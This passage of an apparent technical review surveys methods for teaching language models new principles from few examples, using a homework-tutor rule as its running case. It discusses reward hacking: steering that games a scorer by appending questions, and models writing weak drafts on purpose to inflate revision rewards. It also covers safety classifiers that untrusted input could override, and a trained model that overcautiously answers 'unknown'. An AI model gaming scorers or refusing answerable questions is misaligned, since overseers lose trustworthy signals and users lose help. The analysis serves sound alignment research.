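*VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that takes a value profile as input. A frozen backbone first writes a response. A detector then rates the response on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, achievement and benevolence. A translator converts an instruction such as "make this more conservation-oriented" into changes to those ten ratings, which gives a target. Finally, a rewriter uses the response and the target to produce a new version.

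The rewriter is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning. Its reward added a score for matching the direction of the target profile to a score for preserving the original meaning. It scored 0.87 for preserving meaning, compared with 0.84 for the best prompted commercial model. It scored 0.71 for matching the target, compared with 0.67 for the same Qwen model without this training and up to 0.76 for Gemini 3 Pro, which changed the meaning far more.

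VISA requires no examples for a new profile, since the profile is just ten numbers. A few examples could supply those numbers when nobody can state them. One untested way would be to run the detector *D* on matched pairs and average the differences:

$$\Delta v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[D\big(x_i, y_i^{\text{follow}}\big) - D\big(x_i, y_i^{\text{break}}\big)\Big]$$

Eight pairs might be enough to estimate ten averages. VISA can also search for an unknown profile. It briefly trains a copy of the base model on text rewritten to match each candidate profile, then moves towards the profiles that earn a higher reward. In the reported test, the reward depended on both mathematical accuracy and how well the model kept its original values. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the search reduced value drift by 43% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, at nearly the same accuracy. Agreement with the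 teachers' labels could serve as the reward instead, though many profiles would probably agree with all sixteen labels.

The tutoring principle, however, may not correspond to any setting of the ten numbers. A hint perhaps shows more self-direction than a finished answer, but so does a finished answer followed by "feel free to find your own method". The principle also conflicts with the rewriter's training, because turning a solution into a hint means leaving out that *x* = 5, and the reward for preserving meaning penalises lost information. Chen, Yang and colleagues present the design as open to new value dimensions, but in their conclusion they leave values beyond Schwartz's to future research.

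### When the new principle is a duty

Every method here that trains in advance depends on the new case resembling the training cases. In most of these tests, the new users come from the same dataset or generating process as the training users, and performance can still drop. When Lee and colleagues tested the method of Shenfeld and colleagues on simulated users with very diverse tastes, it was right 94.4% of the time for users in the training data and 81.1% for new ones. Singh and colleagues trained on invented users and tested on real people in their human study, but the questions still concerned everyday preferences. None of the main experiments trains on one kind of standard and tests on another.

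Moving from preferences to duties is one such change. A pupil with an essay due tomorrow may well prefer the finished essay, so a tutor that learned from pupils' choices could break the rule more often. Learning from teachers' choices avoids this problem but not others.

Comparisons show which response is better, but not whether either is acceptable. If two replies both give away the answer, one still wins the comparison. In the Bradley-Terry model, adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so the rewards have no natural zero. SVGT's module needs a zero point to decide when to intervene. The teachers' labels provide the missing information because they mark whether each reply breaks the principle, so a module meant for duties should be trained on such labels.

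A weighted sum also allows enough helpfulness to outweigh breaking a rule. Suppose the reward is a reply's helpfulness plus 2 if it follows the rule. A reply that breaks the rule with a helpfulness of 4 then beats one that follows it with a helpfulness of 1. When helpfulness has a maximum, a large enough weight prevents this. But a few comparisons can show only that the weight is large enough for the trade-offs they contain, and a later violation may offer a larger gain in helpfulness.

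The condition about graded work is also a problem, because factorisation gives each user one set of weights for all prompts. Lee and colleagues leave adapting the weights to the query for future work. A base score could depend on whether the work is graded, but only if some training users made choices that depended on it. Duties usually have conditions and exceptions like this, unlike most preferences about tone or length.

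### A proposal for training SVGT's module in episodes

Nobody appears to have published an episodic version of SVGT's training. The following proposed design combines the SVGT paper's stages with the methods above.

In the first two stages, which train the encoder, each step would draw a principle, sixteen support examples and a set of query examples. The encoder maps all of them to points in the value space. The difference between class means in the support set gives a temporary scorer with weights *w*<sub>S</sub> and constant *b*<sub>S</sub>, exactly as in the simplest recipe of the previous section. Its errors on the query examples then adjust the encoder's weights *θ*:

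$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in Q}\log\big(1+e^{-y\,(w_S\cdot z_\theta(x)\,+\,b_S)}\big)\Big] + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$$

As before, *y* is +1 for a violation and −1 otherwise. The last term is the original safety loss, with its own permanent scorer, so that the encoder keeps the old principle while learning to accommodate others. In image classification, this type of design is called a prototypical network. It would encourage the encoder to arrange the value space so that sixteen examples are enough to find roughly the right direction. A learned network could produce the scorer instead, as in the method of Kobalczyk and colleagues. This might work better for principles that no straight boundary can express, but the network would have more to learn from the same collection.

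In the third stage, the encoder would stay frozen while the generator was trained on many principles. Each episode would compute a correction from its temporary scorer and train the generator to produce bridge tokens that make a reply following the principle more likely. The generator would then be trained on hundreds of directions, while the original was trained on only one. This stage needs good replies for every principle as well as labels.

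SVGT's encoder was trained on about 150,000 samples. With 300 labelled cases per principle, a dataset of that size would cover 500 principles. A language model could draft most of the cases, but people would have to check that the labels follow from the stated principle.

Some of the training principles should contradict each other. For example, one could require a medical assistant for nurses to give the full answer at once, while another could forbid a tutor from doing so. If nearly all the principles agreed about which replies are good, the module could do well by ignoring the support examples and scoring general quality. Developers can check for this by swapping in support examples from a different principle. If accuracy on the query examples hardly changes, the module isn't using the support examples. The collection also needs principles with conditions, exceptions and priorities, because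 training only on unconditional rules gives the module no practice at detecting conditions such as "on graded work".

To test whether the preparation carries over to tutoring, developers would have to leave every principle about education out of the training collection. No one knows how many other principles the collection would then need, or how varied they would have to be. The preparation is worthwhile only for a service that expects to adopt many principles over time. For a single new principle, labelling a few hundred tutoring replies and fitting an ordinary scorer would take much less work.

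## Turning the new score into behaviour while keeping the old principles

Even if the new scorer correctly flags every finished answer the tutor gives on graded work, the tutor could still fail to help its pupils, because a scorer only rates existing text. It can mark a finished derivation as a violation, but it doesn't supply the hint that should replace it. A refusal or a change of subject would avoid the violation just as well as a good hint.

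Timing also makes this harder. SVGT's module updates its guidance only every few tokens, so a backbone can write "*x* = 5", and the pupil can read it, before the next update. A scorer fitted to whole replies may also react only after the answer appears, so the teachers could label some replies that stop just before it. Alternatively, the service could hold back each reply until the module has checked all of it, which would mean a short wait.

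### Getting a hint out of the backbone

The least demanding option is to reuse SVGT's generator and pass it the new correction, which requires no further training. When only the old scorer reacts, the safety guidance is unchanged. The generator can also steer the model towards answering with warnings or advice instead of refusing. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the unguided Llama-3.2-3B refused to help find free streams of martial arts fights, while the guided model answered and warned about malware and legality. In another, the unguided model declined to say how a young man could avoid being perceived as a rapist, while the guided model gave advice about consent and boundaries.

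These are only a handful of examples, and the requests are mild enough that the safety correction was probably close to zero. If so, the change came from the generator's other components, such as its learned base vector, and is weak evidence of what a tutoring correction would do. Because the generator pushed towards refusal on the bomb prompt, a tutoring correction still seems at least as likely to make the model decline to help with homework as to make it give hints.

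Retraining the generator on a few good replies would show it what a hint looks like. The set of sixteen examples proposed earlier contains eight: five hints, two full solutions to ungraded work and one refusal. These replies provide more training signal than labels, since eight replies of 60 tokens each give 480 next-token predictions. But the eight replies cover very few situations, and with seven bridge tokens on Llama-3.2-3B, the base vector and the position vectors alone contain about 25,000 numbers. The generator could easily learn the teachers' favourite phrases and little else.

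Training a second generator would leave the old one intact, but the backbone would then attend to two sets of bridge tokens. Chen and colleagues found that five to ten tokens worked best and that fifteen slightly reduced fluency. Two sets of seven would total fourteen, close to the number that reduced fluency.

A third option is to use the few responses to generate more. The backbone writes thousands of drafts, the new scorer filters them, and the generator trains on those that pass. This could supply as much text as SVGT's original training used, but the quality depends heavily on the drafts. Suppose the scorer judges both good and bad drafts correctly 70% of the time. If only 10 in every 100 drafts are proper hints, the filter keeps 7 of them along with 27 bad drafts, so 21% of the training set is good. If the developers instruct the backbone to write hints and 80 in 100 drafts are proper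 hints, the filter keeps 56 good drafts and 6 bad ones, so 90% of the training set is good, mostly because of the instruction.

The bad drafts that pass are specifically the finished answers that this scorer mistakes for hints, so training on them would teach the generator to exploit the scorer's errors. A different judge should filter the drafts, such as a language model given the written principle, and the teachers should read a sample of what it keeps. A sample of 100 is enough to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 30% one. The developers would also need to include the original safe responses in the training data so that the generator doesn't lose its ability to refuse.

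Of these options, generating and filtering looks the most promising for a service that can check the results, though nobody appears to have tried any of them on SVGT's module. A service could also avoid the generator by having the backbone write eight drafts and sending the one with the best score. Writing eight drafts takes about eight times as much computation as writing one, and if only one draft in ten is a hint, there is a 43% chance that none of the eight is.

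### When every reply ends with a question

All these methods search for text with a better score, and the search can find replies that improve the score without improving the teaching, which is called over-optimisation. The lengthened wrong answers in PreferenceHack exploited a similar weakness, but a test designer had chosen that weakness in advance, whereas here the steering finds it.

The teachers' first eight examples show how. All four hints ended with a question, and none of the four finished answers did. Let *g* be 1 if a reply gives away the answer and 0 if not, and let *q* be the number of questions at its end. If the value space had just these two dimensions, the difference between class means would give the scorer

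$$D'(z) = g - q$$

A finished answer scores 1 and a hint with a question scores −1. Adding "Does that make sense?" to the finished answer lowers its score to 0, where SVGT's correction stops. Adding "Shall we try another?" as well lowers it to −1, the same score as a real hint. A backbone that has already started on a solution can add two closing questions much more easily than it can write a different reply. Before long, it still gives pupils the answers but ends every reply with a question, even when the pupil has said goodbye.

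Better examples remove this shortcut, but a score learned from sixteen labels will contain others. In the simple model used earlier, with 256 dimensions, the fitted direction was about 70 degrees from the correct one. A step of length 1 along the fitted direction moves 0.35 units in the correct direction and 0.94 units at right angles to it, toward whatever features happened to match the labels.

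The same model shows why developers might make the steps too large. The average violation lies 1.5 units from the true boundary. On new violations, SVGT's shortest step to the fitted boundary would average only about 0.7 units and move 0.25 units closer to the true boundary. The developers would see little change and might increase the step size. Covering the full distance would take steps about six times as long, and the sideways drift would then reach 4 units. The support examples would provide no evidence of how the backbone behaves that far out.

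Over-optimisation can also happen while the generator is training. SVGT's safety loss for a token position with score *s* is

$$\log(1+e^{s}) + \alpha \max(0, s)$$

The first term keeps shrinking as the score falls below zero, so it always pushes the generator towards lower scores. On held-out data, the loss fell below 0.0004, which corresponds to a score of about −8 if all positions score alike, far past the boundary between harmful and harmless.

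Over-optimisation seems to have done limited damage in the case of safety, since HarmBench's independent classifier showed about as large an improvement on Llama-3.2-3B as SVGT's own scorer did on WildGuardMix. The two tests use different prompts, but a badly over-optimised score would probably have produced a larger gap. The GPT-2 examples do seem somewhat formulaic. Four of the five guided replies to harmful requests begin "I cannot", and some then drift into nonsense while keeping a very low risk score. GPT-2 generates weak text, so the guidance may not be the cause. A scorer fitted to sixteen examples would probably be much easier to exploit.

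The module can cap the size of each correction and stop once the new score reaches the range of the good support examples. For training, the developers can use a loss that is flat below a chosen margin, so the generator gains nothing from adding a third closing question. A cap limits the damage from shortcuts, but it also limits real progress, so a reply that needs a large change may stay bad.

**Requiring several scorers to agree** can help because a shortcut that fools one may not fool another. Splitting the sixteen examples between two scorers is a poor way to get this protection. In the simple model, each half-set scorer is right 65% of the time. The two agree on about 54% of new replies, and are right on 77% of those. A single scorer fitted to all sixteen examples does slightly better, at about 80%, if it skips the roughly 46% of replies it scores closest to zero. And if every hint in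 the set ends with a question, both halves will teach the same mistake. Scorers that use different evidence are more useful, such as one on the value space and a language model that checks the reply against the written rule.

In the figures above, accuracy rises from 70% to 80% if the scorer abstains on nearly half of the replies. But abstaining leaves the backbone to its default behaviour, which is to answer the question, so the tutor needs a better fallback. When it's unclear whether the work is graded, the tutor can ask. When it's unclear whether a draft gives too much away, the service can have the backbone try again with the principle in its prompt, and save the case for a teacher to label.

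### Adding the scores or ranking the principles

With two scorers, the module needs a rule for when they disagree. Chen and colleagues don't give one, so the choice has to be justified by argument.

One example is the pupil who asks how to make a poisonous gas and says it's for a graded chemistry assignment. The scores below are invented. As before, a score above zero means a violation, and lower is better. The tutoring scorer rates refusals as mildly bad because they offer no next step.

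| Reply | Harm score | Tutoring score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full synthesis | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| First step of the synthesis | 0.5 | −3 | −2.5 |
| Refusal | −2 | 1 | −1 |

A weighted sum with equal weights picks the reply that gives the first step of the synthesis, which breaks the old prohibition. Strict priority discards every reply with a harm score above zero before comparing tutoring scores, so only the refusal remains.

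Doubling the weight on harm would fix this case, since the first step would score −2 and the refusal −3. But if another request had harm scores of 0.1 and −0.1 and the same tutoring scores, the weight would have to exceed 20. Because a linear scorer has no maximum, no fixed weight is large enough for every request.

Strict priority needs a threshold to work. If the system chose the reply with the lowest harm score and used the tutoring score only to break ties, it would refuse to help with algebra whenever a refusal had a slightly lower harm score than a hint. Any reply with a harm score below zero has to count as satisfying the old principle, so that the tutoring score can decide among those replies.

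Strict priority also enforces the old scorer's mistakes. A pupil may have graded homework on why people shouldn't mix bleach and ammonia, and a false alarm would block every useful reply, however high its tutoring score. A weighted sum would sometimes let the useful reply through. For a prohibition on serious harm, occasionally blocking a useful reply is probably acceptable. For two matters of degree, such as brevity and warmth, a weighted sum makes more sense because one can reasonably be reduced a little to gain more of the other.

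A module that steers can apply priority to the corrections as well. If Δ′ is the tutoring correction and *w* the harm scorer's weights, the module can remove whatever part of Δ′ would raise the harm score:

$$\Delta'_{\text{new}} = \Delta' - \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta'\cdot w)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$$

The corrected step can no longer raise the harm score in the value space, but this doesn't guarantee that the text will be harmless, because the generator still has to turn the step into bridge tokens and the backbone has to respond to them. The harm scorer would still need to check the finished reply.

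### Selecting the relevant values for each prompt

A system can first select the principles relevant to each prompt instead of combining all of them every time. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a pool of 31 values, including Schwartz's ten basic values, moral theories such as utilitarianism and Confucianism, and safety values such as truthfulness and harmfulness. A classifier rates how relevant each value is to the prompt and selects the top six. For each selected value, the system adds that value's direction to a Llama model's hidden states while the model writes a comment. A backbone model then combines the comments into an answer, or uses the comment that matches a requested value.

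The main test used VITAL, a benchmark of health questions on which people's values differ. When the goal was to cover the range of relevant values, VISPA scored highest on five of the seven language models tested. On the two Qwen models, a method that prompts the model to play different roles scored higher.

The evidence for selecting values is mixed. Zheng and colleagues compared their six selected values, drawn from a pool of 31, with a fixed set of Schwartz's ten. Selection brought the answers closer to the distribution of human opinions on all six backbones, but it improved the coverage of values on only four and reduced it on the other two. Some of the benefit may also come from the larger pool rather than from selection.

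Another test asked whether responses reflected one requested value. These are the accuracies on its scenario-based part, with comments from Llama 3 8B.

| Backbone | Unsteered | With VISPA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 19.8% | 41.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.3% | 49.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 48.5% | 50.2% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 65.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.7% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.7% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72.1% | 63.9% |

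VISPA helped the four backbones that started lowest and hurt the three that started highest. A capable backbone may already be able to reflect the value and do worse when given a steered comment. A tutoring service should therefore measure how well its backbone reflects the value without steering before adding any.

Zheng and colleagues also describe a way to limit steering strength. A linear probe *P* estimates the probability that a hidden state *h* expresses the value, and the system looks for the smallest change along the value's direction *v* that makes the probability high enough:

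$$\min |\epsilon| \quad \text{such that} \quad P(h + \epsilon v) \ge P_0$$

This rule resembles SVGT's shortest step to the boundary, and it depends just as much on the probe having learned the right direction. The paper's main text and appendix differ on which version of the method uses the rule, so the results don't show how much it contributes.

Selecting values by relevance is a risky way to handle prohibitions. In VISPA's coverage test, harmfulness was among the top six values for 66% of prompts and dropped out for the rest. Many of the remaining prompts may have posed no danger, but the harm scorer should run on every prompt so that protection against harm doesn't depend on a relevance ranking.

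The tutoring principle is a better candidate for selection because it applies only to graded work. One classifier could detect whether the work is graded, and the new scorer would then only need to detect finished answers, so a single linear scorer would not have to represent both conditions. The classifier might not need the teachers' examples, since a homework service's records often show which assignments count towards a mark. Selection should also be kept simple for speed. VISPA takes 6.6 seconds to rate the values and 37 to 46 seconds to write the comments for one prompt.

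### Controlling how strongly a value shows

Weights and step sizes work as intended only if turning a value up or down has a predictable effect. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking ten language models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to express 32 values at four intensities, from "strongly rejects" (−2) to "strongly values" (+2), on 500 prompts. All the main experiments steered the models through their prompts. The paper briefly reports that methods acting on activations or embeddings gave limited control.

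Intensity was hard to measure. When different language models rated the same text for a value on a scale from −10 to 10, they disagreed in 48% of cases about whether it supported or opposed the value. Kim and colleagues instead had a model rank each response among reference texts of known intensity, then computed a score from the ranks. In their comparison, ranking cut that disagreement to 29%. Teachers who want to know how strongly a tutor withholds answers might also get more consistent results by ranking its replies than by scoring them directly.

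The models responded differently to the same request. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed on socially approved values such as benevolence, even at −2. Qwen3 and gpt-oss followed positive targets but mostly not negative ones. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 changed a lot in both directions. The response also depended on the value. Conformity hardly moved, while hedonism was easy to raise and hard to reduce. A strength setting tuned on one model is therefore unlikely to suit another.

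The uneven response to negative targets may affect how the teachers should frame their principle. If the pattern carries over from broad values to tutoring, it would be easier to steer a backbone towards "give the next step" than towards "don't give finished answers", which requires it to do less of something it does readily. Nobody has tested this, but it's another reason to train the generator on good hints as well as on a penalty for violations.

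Combining values was less predictable still. The effects of two similar values roughly added up, so asking for one at +2 and the other at +1 shifted the response in about that proportion. Opposed values traded off, so when Kim and colleagues asked models to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, one fell sharply while the other moved little or rose slightly. With five values at +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, the value at +2 largely determined the result. Negative targets mostly weakened their values and seldom reversed them. When universalism was at +2 and the closely related benevolence at −2, benevolence ended up near neutral.

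That pattern could recur in any system that expresses an old prohibition as a negative target next to a strong new goal. "Always move the pupil forward" at +2 could overwhelm "give no dangerous instructions" at −2, despite their equal magnitude. Kim and colleagues tested broad values in prompts, where a partial effect is still some success. In the poisonous gas example, a partly effective prohibition could still let through the first step of the synthesis, so the prohibition belongs in a separate check that can reject the whole reply.

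## Giving the model the principle in words

The tutoring service's teachers can already state their principle in a sentence: "on graded work, give the next step, not the finished answer". They could include that sentence in the backbone's input. It mentions graded work but not maths or closing questions, so it excludes the accidental rules that the sixteen examples were arranged to rule out. It also needs no labels, scorer or generator. But the backbone has to understand the sentence as the teachers do and act on it.

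Developers usually put such a sentence in the system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation. Its effect depends on the backbone model. In the SVGT tests described earlier, a safety prompt barely affected GPT-2 but helped the three larger backbones considerably.

If a service has too many rules for one prompt, it can store them separately and look up the relevant ones. *Align on the Fly* (2023) introduced one such method, On-the-fly Preference Optimization. Its store held 957,778 rules, nearly all from Chinese laws and regulations, plus about 4,000 moral rules from sources such as school textbooks and company guidelines. An embedding model turns each rule and the user's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The system finds the rules closest to the question and adds them to the prompt. The operator can change a rule by editing the store.

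Retrieving stored rules raised the scores of most of the 15 language models tested on five sets of multiple-choice questions about law and morality. GPT-4 wrote some of those questions from the same rules. The results show that a model can use a rule supplied with a question, which is easier than following one through a long conversation.

Searching by similarity could also miss the tutor's rule, because a pupil's message asking whether *x* = 2 has little in common with a sentence about graded work. A service with only a few principles should keep them all in the prompt.

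### Checking a draft against the principle

A model that breaks a principle while writing may still detect the violation afterwards. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method that requires no training. The model first answers with a constitution, a written list of principles, in its prompt. It then rates its answer against each principle from 1 to 5. If any rating is below 3, it writes a critique and then a revised answer; otherwise, it keeps the first answer.

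The tutor might draft the full derivation of *x* = 5, score it 1 on the tutoring principle, and note in its critique that the pupil has nothing left to work out. The revision could then suggest substituting 2 into the equation. This works only if the service holds back the draft, so the pupil has to wait for the revision.

Bell and colleagues wrote one constitution of twelve principles and another of ten, with deliberately unusual demands, such as including a historical parallel from a non-Western context. They tested each on 500 prompts. GPT-4.1 rated the answers, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. The table shows the average violation rate per principle.

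| Model | Twelve principles, prompt only | Twelve principles, Reflect | Ten principles, prompt only | Ten principles, Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 7.7% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% | 13.3% | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 2.9% | 13.8% | 7.7% |

Reflect reduced violations in every case, but even low violation rates add up over a long constitution. If answers violate each of twelve principles 3.5% of the time, ten answers contain about four violations.

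In their abstract, Bell and colleagues claim an improvement over "few-shot prompting", but their baseline is the same model with the constitution in its prompt and no worked examples. The results therefore don't show whether Reflect would beat a prompt containing the teachers' sixteen labelled replies.

On the twelve principles, Reflect used 3,717 tokens per answer with GPT-4.1-Mini, five times as many as the system prompt alone. The researchers also adapted Self-Refine, an earlier method of critique and revision. One round of it used 7,277 tokens per answer and had a violation rate of 1.8%. That was about half of Reflect's rate on this constitution, though the researchers describe the two methods' violation rates as comparable.

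Bell and colleagues also suspect that their judge favours answers that list the principles. For example, a tutor might get credit for saying it will give only the next step, even if it then gives more.

### Training a model to follow principles it hasn't seen

Reflect relies on the reasoning ability the backbone model already has. Reflect-Reasoning, a later method described in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to draft, evaluate and revise in a single pass. This training changes the model's weights once, and afterwards a developer can supply new principles in the prompt.

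The principles, such as "generate responses that are friendly", come from what people said they wanted from AI. Bell and colleagues used 125 for training and kept 16 others for testing. For each training prompt they drew a random constitution from the 125, so the model can't do well by memorising one set of rules. This works like the episodes described earlier, with written principles in place of support examples.

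The first of two training phases is supervised. The untrained model drafts an answer, and GPT-4.1 decides whether to revise it and writes any critique and revision. The model then learns to produce the whole sequence itself. Bell and colleagues adjusted the mix so that two thirds of the examples include a revision.

The second phase uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each answer's reward is a weighted sum:

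$$R = w_1 r_{\text{format}} + w_2 r_{\text{draft}} + w_3 r_{\text{revision}} + w_4 r_{\text{both}} + w_5 r_{\text{rank}} + w_6 r_{\text{length}}$$

The first term rewards the correct format. The next two come from a judge model, which compares the draft with the untrained model's answer and the revision with the draft. Each comparison is worth +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and up to −1 for a loss, and winning both earns a bonus. The rank term compares the final answers within the group, and the length term penalises output beyond 512 tokens.

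The draft comparison closes an obvious loophole. Without it, the model could write poor drafts on purpose so that its revisions looked like improvements.

Bell and colleagues trained five models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Claude Opus 4.8 judged which of two answers followed the principles better. On held-out principles, the trained models won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with the untrained models given a system prompt, and 66.8% to 86.9% with untrained models prompted to reflect, counting ties as half a win. Human raters broadly agreed with Claude, though they favored the trained models by smaller margins.

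They also tested the models on ethical standards from finance and medicine, which were absent from training.

| Model | Finance, against system prompt | Finance, against prompted reflection | Medicine, against system prompt | Medicine, against prompted reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 70.2% | 68.1% | 84.2% | 76.4% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 73.2% | 71.8% | 88.6% | 86.3% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 62.7% | 57.2% | 82.9% | 79.8% |
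| Mistral-7B | 51.5% | 58.5% | 63.0% | 59.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 82.4% | 80.2% | 90.5% | 85.7% |

The preference methods discussed earlier were not tested this way, with training on general values followed by a test on professional duties. The advantage mostly held, but it shrank in finance, where Mistral did no better than chance against the system prompt. Results were weaker still in law. With twelve legal principles, the trained Qwen model won only 16% of comparisons with the system prompt, although Bell and colleagues doubt that their judge is reliable there.

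The trained models revised 97% of their drafts, compared with 57% for prompted reflection. In cases where both methods revised, the larger Olmo model's win rate on held-out principles fell from 84.5% to 58.6%, and neither Olmo model's lead was clearly above chance. Tulu still won 82.9% of comparisons. For some models, then, much of the benefit of training may come from revising more often.

Final answers were also twice as long on average, 568 tokens compared with 284. When the trained model's revision was the same length as its rival's or shorter, Tulu still won 76% of cases and Mistral 73%, but the smaller Olmo model won only 45%. The two largest models produced too few short answers to test. Length is a particular problem for a tutor, because a longer hint has more room to give away the solution.

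Total token use fell from 3,487 for prompted reflection to 2,148, because the model no longer needs separate prompts for each step. But the model generated 1,424 of those tokens, compared with 805 under prompted reflection, and generating tokens usually costs more than reading them. Using only the system prompt took 961 tokens in total.

The training seems to need only limited help from a stronger model. The trained version beat prompted reflection 64.4% of the time after the first phase alone, 79.7% when an untrained copy of Tulu was the judge in the second phase, and 86.9% when a stronger model was the judge. GPT-4.1 still wrote much of the first-phase data in all three versions.

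Constitutional AI trains a model on a fixed set of principles. Bell and colleagues trained an Olmo-3-7B model this way and compared it with Reflect-Reasoning, their own version of the same model. With the constitution in both models' prompts, Reflect-Reasoning won 77.1% of comparisons on held-out principles, 72.4% in medicine and 59.0% in finance. These comparisons measure how well each model follows unfamiliar principles. A model retrained on the new principles might do much better.

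A model that follows whatever principles it receives could be dangerous, so Bell and colleagues gave a trained Tulu model four harmful principles, including an instruction to give dangerous information. The model complied with a harmful request in 1 of 487 responses, compared with 2 of 492 for the untrained model. On direct requests from HarmBench, the attack success rate under harmful instructions was 1.9% after training and 3.1% before, a difference within the margin of error. These instructions were openly harmful, so the test doesn't cover a principle that sounds reasonable but permits harm in some cases.

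**When a rule has a condition.** A bias test gave a more worrying result for the tutor. Some of its questions about people can't be answered from the context, so the right answer is "unknown". For others, the context gives the answer. Under one constitution, the model was supposed to choose "unknown" only when the context didn't settle the question. After training, its accuracy on the questions with enough context fell from 48.8% to 5.4%, because it chose "unknown" far too often.

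General caution may explain part of this, since the trained model also did badly under a constitution that told it to choose a person. Even so, a tutor that similarly ignored the condition "on graded work" would withhold solutions from pupils who were only revising.

### Classifiers that read a policy

A separate check on the tutor's replies doesn't need a scorer fitted to examples either. A service can use a classifier that takes a written policy and a conversation and outputs whether the conversation breaks the policy.

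Older safety classifiers, such as the Llama Guard series, sort text into fixed risk categories, as Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *SafePyramid*. Newer ones accept a policy when they run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two openly available models that reason about a developer's policy before labelling the content. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends them when developers, like the teachers, have too few labelled samples to train a good classifier.

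OpenAI acknowledges in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its policy-reading models. Maginative reports in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* that the larger of these models was 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's internal test of multiple policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5.

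Zhang and colleagues tested how well models apply unfamiliar policies, using 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies. A model had to identify every rule that a conversation broke and no others. The best model, GPT-5.5, got the full set right in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. Its accuracy fell to 35.3% when exceptions and conditions linked the rules, and to 12.9% when the researchers also rewrote the policies in invented terms.

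These scores look worse than they would for a single rule because each policy has about 20 rules. If a model's errors on them were independent, accuracies of about 97%, 95% and 90% per rule would produce the three results. The tutoring principle is one short rule in familiar language, so a classifier could do much better on it. But scores dropped when rules were linked, and the same might happen here because the principle has a condition and gives way to the prohibition on harm.

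Some newer classifiers are trained to handle changing rules. *SingGuard* (2026) lets developers narrow, extend or replace its default policy. Its training includes counterfactual labels, which change the verdict to match a different policy. *AdaGuard* (2026) takes a numbered list of rules, and its 4-billion-parameter model reached 89.3% accuracy on one benchmark of custom policies and 71.8% on another. AdaGuard also keeps the policy in its trusted instructions and marks the conversation as untrusted input. A similar separation might make it harder for a pupil's messages to override the checker's rule.

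Speed matters if the check has to finish before the pupil sees the reply. *LPG* (2026) found that classifiers that write out their reasoning were more than ten times slower, so its method compresses most of the reasoning into internal representations. *Jev-Guard* (2026) selects the applicable policy from an editable tree and then classifies the case, taking 240 milliseconds on average for both steps. It chose the right policy 93.1% of the time, and its errors are another reason to check every reply for harm separately.

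However, *ConsisGuard* (2026) acknowledges that incomplete or ambiguous policies may still cause failures, even with a classifier trained to connect its reasoning to the rules. If the teachers haven't decided whether a practice test counts as graded work, the classifier will have to guess.

### Turning examples into written principles

The teachers can also combine words with examples, most simply by putting the principle and some labelled replies in the same prompt. Adding examples gave mixed results in the tests of judges and value profiles described earlier. A few examples could still clarify a term such as "finished answer", but the teachers should check that they improve the tutor's replies.

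A language model can also infer the principle from the examples and write it down. In Singh and colleagues' tests on personal preferences, a similar step improved results: the model first inferred a description of the person.

Inverse Constitutional AI applies the same idea to whole datasets. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model proposes principles that might explain people's choices between responses. The method then groups similar proposals and keeps the ones that best predict the choices. But each choice can fit several principles, as the teachers' labels can.

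Bell and colleagues illustrate this with a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two candidate responses both ask for clarification, and an annotator preferred the longer one. A model that saw only this choice might infer that the annotator prefers detail. But the annotator wrote that they chose it because the shorter one seemed dismissive, partly because it asked the user to rephrase the message in English.

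Their own method, Grounded Constitutional AI, starts from such reasons. A language model rewrites each reason as a general principle, an embedding model helps to group similar ones, and the language model summarises each group. To score a summary, a language model uses it to predict the original choices and abstains when it doesn't apply:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{choices where the principle applies} + 9}$$

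The 9 added to the denominator penalises principles that rarely apply, which makes sense for a large dataset but not for sixteen examples. A perfect rule that applied only to the four examples contrasting graded and ungraded work would score 4/13, or 0.31. A less accurate rule that applied to all sixteen and got twelve right would score 12/25, or 0.48. The teachers would need a much smaller constant to avoid discarding an important condition.

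In a survey of 51 people, 80% preferred the resulting constitution to one produced by Inverse Constitutional AI. This is weak evidence that the reasons helped, because half of the preferred constitution's principles came instead from people's general statements about how AI should behave. When another group rated the principles one at a time, those from the preferred constitution did no better and scored slightly lower on fairness.

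*Align on the Fly* offers a simpler way to write a rule from a labelled case. GPT-4 explained why each of 1,000 everyday behaviours was expected, acceptable or unexpected, and the system stored the explanations as rules. The teachers could turn their sixteen replies into rules the same way, but they should supply their own reasons so that the model doesn't have to guess them.

The teachers could also ask the model for several candidate rules and reject any that are plainly wrong. If two rules look plausible, the model can write a case where they give different answers, and the teachers can label it next.

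### When to use words and when to use examples

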